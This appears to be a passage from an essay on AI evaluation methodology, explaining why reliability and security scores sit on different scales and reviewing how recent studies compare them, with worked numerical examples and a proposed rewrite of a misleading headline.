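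Linking is more promising within one dimension. If testers replace an old set of attacks with a new set of the same kind, they can run several models on both and use the results to relate the two scales. The conversion needs care because an error in it can affect every examinee's score, as *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) points out.

### Comparisons that can hold

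Most decisions can be made without subtracting a security score from a reliability score. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, notes that testing programmes can report scores against standards set by experts or relative to a group of test-takers. Both approaches work for AI models, and neither requires reliability and security to share a scale. The table lists the main comparisons a score table can support and what each assumes.

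| Comparison | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension across models | Same items, evidence and rule, and a grader that errs about equally for every model | Self-preference or leniency differs between models |
| One model over time | Same items and grader for both versions | A new version is also a new self-grader, or its developer has trained it on the known attacks |
| Each score against its own threshold | A threshold fixed in advance, for scores produced in the same way | An inflated score clears the threshold |
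| Rank within each dimension | Same models in both rankings, with differences larger than the error | Tiny differences turn into several places |
| Weighted total | Weights that reflect how much a point in each dimension matters to the user | The winner changes with the weights |

Self-graded scores can rank models in the wrong order even when the comparison covers only one dimension. Suppose a rival answers 88% of the questions correctly, has the same sensitivity of 0.98 and catches 70% of its wrong answers. It would give itself 90. The invented model, with 84% accuracy, gives itself 92 and ranks higher because it overlooks more of its own errors. Differences in self-preference between models can have the same effect. An external judge gives every model the same grader, but an evaluator still has to check the judge's errors separately for each model. That check is especially important if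 the judge or a closely related model is among those being compared.

Security scores are usually hard to compare over time because the attacks change. Suppose the old version of a model resisted 61% of last year's attacks and the new version resists 58% of this year's. If the old version would resist only 45% of this year's attacks, the new version has improved by 13 points, even though its score is lower than the old version's was last year. Testers should keep the old version available, or at least the old attacks, so that they can test both versions on the same attacks.

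The most useful comparison for a buyer is often between each score and a minimum requirement. Suppose a company needs at least 75% of answers to be right and at least 90% of its test attacks to fail. The invented model's accuracy is probably between 80% and 88%, so it meets the first requirement. If its security score comes from 400 usable verdicts and the judge's error rates are exact, the corrected score is between about 64% and 76%, allowing only for sampling error. That is well below the second requirement, so the company can tell that security needs improvement without deciding whether the model is more reliable than secure. The thresholds must apply to corrected scores, because a company that required 90% accuracy would wrongly accept this model if it relied on the self-graded score of 92%.

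Ranks avoid the problem of unequal scales, but they hide the distances between models. A model that is third of 12 for reliability and ninth of 12 for security is weaker on security relative to the others. It may still resist nearly every attack if the other models do too.

A weighted total requires the most judgement, because the weights determine how many points of security a point of reliability is worth. RiskRubric's current weights of 16% for reliability and 20% for security treat five points of reliability as worth four points of security. With equal weights, the invented model's corrected scores average 77, so it scores below a rival with 78 for both properties. If reliability counts for 70%, the invented model scores higher, by 79.8 to 78. Grading errors also affect the total. Using the uncorrected reliability score of 92 instead of 84 would raise the equally weighted average to 81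 and put the invented model ahead again.

### How published comparisons deal with the problem

Several recent studies present reliability and security scores side by side and try to make them more comparable, with mixed success. None claims that subtracting one score from the other gives a meaningful number.

One way to compare reliability with security is to use a common judge. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 121 models with 46 tests in nine areas, including hallucination (mostly factual accuracy) and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some tests had their own judge, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the rest. When Gemma3-27B replaced GPT-OSS-120B, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985.

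That is good evidence that the choice between these two judges hardly affects which scores are high and which are low. It doesn't rule out a constant difference between them, since the correlation would still be 1 if one judge's scores were all exactly ten points higher than the other's. Both judges also appear on the leaderboard, so some of their own scores are self-graded.

The same judge model can grade the same behaviour differently if it sees different evidence. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 72 recorded runs by two business-analytics agents. In one evaluation framework it saw the full log, and in another it saw mainly the text of the reply. The judge passed 38 of the 72 runs (53%) with the log and 24 (33%) with the text. Human reviewers found no fault in 39. The frameworks also used different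 instructions, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. But a table that used the log for reliability and the text for security could show a large gap between the two scores just because the judge saw different evidence.

Another approach, used by Deniz and colleagues, is to rescale every measure to run from 0 to 1. This makes averaging possible but does not give the scores a common meaning. One privacy test measures the correlation between a model's judgements and people's. After rescaling, a model whose judgements were uncorrelated with people's would score 50 out of 100. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a score of 50 means the model refused half of them.

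The *aiXamine* results also show that comparing points and comparing ranks can lead to opposite conclusions. The model labelled GPT-5 scored 83.9 for hallucination and 90.2 for jailbreak resistance, so by points it looks more secure than factual. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, it ranks first for hallucination and eighth for jailbreak resistance, which suggests the opposite. Both results are correct, but they don't show whether the model is more secure than factual.

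The label "GPT-5" is misleading, because the appendix identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. This also weakens one of the paper's main findings about change over time, a 21.7-point fall in privacy from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4o is a full-size model and GPT-5 mini is a smaller one from the next generation, so size may explain part of the fall.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports a sharper reversal, using public results for ten models converted to a common range. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.91 for capability, 0.95 for resisting a single attack attempt and 0.37 for resisting 100 attempts. Its security score is therefore 0.04 above its capability score with one attempt and 0.54 below it with 100.

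Many of the numbers in that table are also uncertain. It marks 13 of its 70 values as estimates, while a second table, which classifies the sources, lists 27 as estimated, including the 100-attempt result for eight of the ten models. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the two labels as distinct, but a reader who relied on the first table would overestimate how complete the evidence is. They say clearly that putting values on the same range does not make the test protocols equivalent, and they recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and disclosure separately. They add that an absolute gap between a score and its target is meaningful only on a defensible common scale.

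Publishers who want a single ranking can at least show how it depends on the weights. Deniz and colleagues ranked their top 15 models under six sets of weights, for uses such as healthcare and coding. Four models came first under at least one set, and switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the pairwise orderings on average. GPT-4o moved from first place for research to fourteenth for coding. The broad tiers were more stable, though, and under 10,000 random sets of weights, one of the four models with the best equally weighted scores came first 82% of the time. A buyer can therefore use the overall ranking to draw up a shortlist, but choosing from that shortlist requires weights suited to the intended use.

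A more promising idea is to measure both properties on the same piece of work. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a score that counts a program only if it passes both its functional tests and a security scan. This avoids having to reconcile separate sets of questions and attacks, and makes the result easy to interpret. They tried the score on three coding agents, two of which were the same model under different instructions. Each agent wrote eight programs for each of ten tasks, and adding the security requirement changed no agent's score.

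This result is weak evidence about the agents, because the test could hardly have come out differently. The scoring guaranteed a perfect security score on five of the ten tasks, which were standard algorithms such as sorting. The scanner looked for seven dangerous patterns and deducted a seventh of the full score for each one it found, so a program with one dangerous pattern still scored 0.86, above the pass mark of 0.80.

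The formula for combining repeated runs made the score even less sensitive. It estimates the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds. With eight runs per task, any task with four or more good programs gets full marks, so half the programs could have been insecure without lowering the score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the easy tasks, the lenient pass mark and the small number of agents, and present the score as a proposal. A stricter version would count the share of all runs that were both correct and secure.

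Zhang and colleagues also compared functional testing with security testing on the same two agents to find faults the developers did not know about. Functional tests found 9 new failures and simulated attacks found 15, with no overlap. The test design caused some of this separation, since the functional tests used normal requests and the attacks used hostile ones.

These counts do not show that the agents were less secure than reliable, because there were 90 attacks but only 40 generated functional tests. Failures previously unknown to the developers occurred at a higher rate in the functional tests (22.5%) than under attack (16.7%). The functional framework also raised fewer false alarms, with a false discovery rate of 6.1% compared with 20.8%. The study does support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that each kind of test finds problems the other misses and that developers should run both.

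### Whether a rough comparison is better than none

A rough comparison is often better than none, but it helps only if its error is likely to be smaller than the difference it is meant to detect. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high is good enough to tell a child from an adult. For the invented model, the known grading errors account for more than half of the gap, and the effect of the items has no obvious limit.

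Someone deciding which weakness to fix first can make a rough comparison by estimating what each one costs. Suppose a company receives 100,000 questions a month and a wrong answer costs it $2 on average. At 84% accuracy, wrong answers cost $32,000 a month. If the company also faces 50 attacks a month, and 30% of them succeed at a cost of $5,000 each, attacks cost $75,000 a month, which makes security the more expensive problem. That order reverses if a successful attack costs only $500, because attacks then cost $7,500 a month.

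These estimates are also rough, particularly because real attackers may do better than the test attacks. But the company can see and change each assumption, and the reliability and security estimates are both in dollars, so they can be compared directly. The calculation doesn't use the 31-point gap, which would be the same in both cases even though the priorities are opposite.

### Rewriting the headline

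The invented model's original headline was "More reliable than secure: 92 against 61". If the publisher has done no audit, the table supports only this:

"The model approved 92% of its own answers. A second model judged that it resisted 61% of attacks."

With the audit of the answers and the supposed check of the judge, the publisher can say more:

"The model answered about 84% of our test questions correctly and resisted about 70% of our test attacks."

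A note below the table should give the interval for each figure and explain that both are estimates, the first corrected using an audit of 280 answers and the second using the judge's measured error rates. It should state where the questions and attacks came from and how many attempts each attack had, which the original table left out. Readers will still notice that 84 is larger than 70, so the note should add that the tests differ in difficulty and that the 14-point difference does not measure how far the model's reliability exceeds its security.
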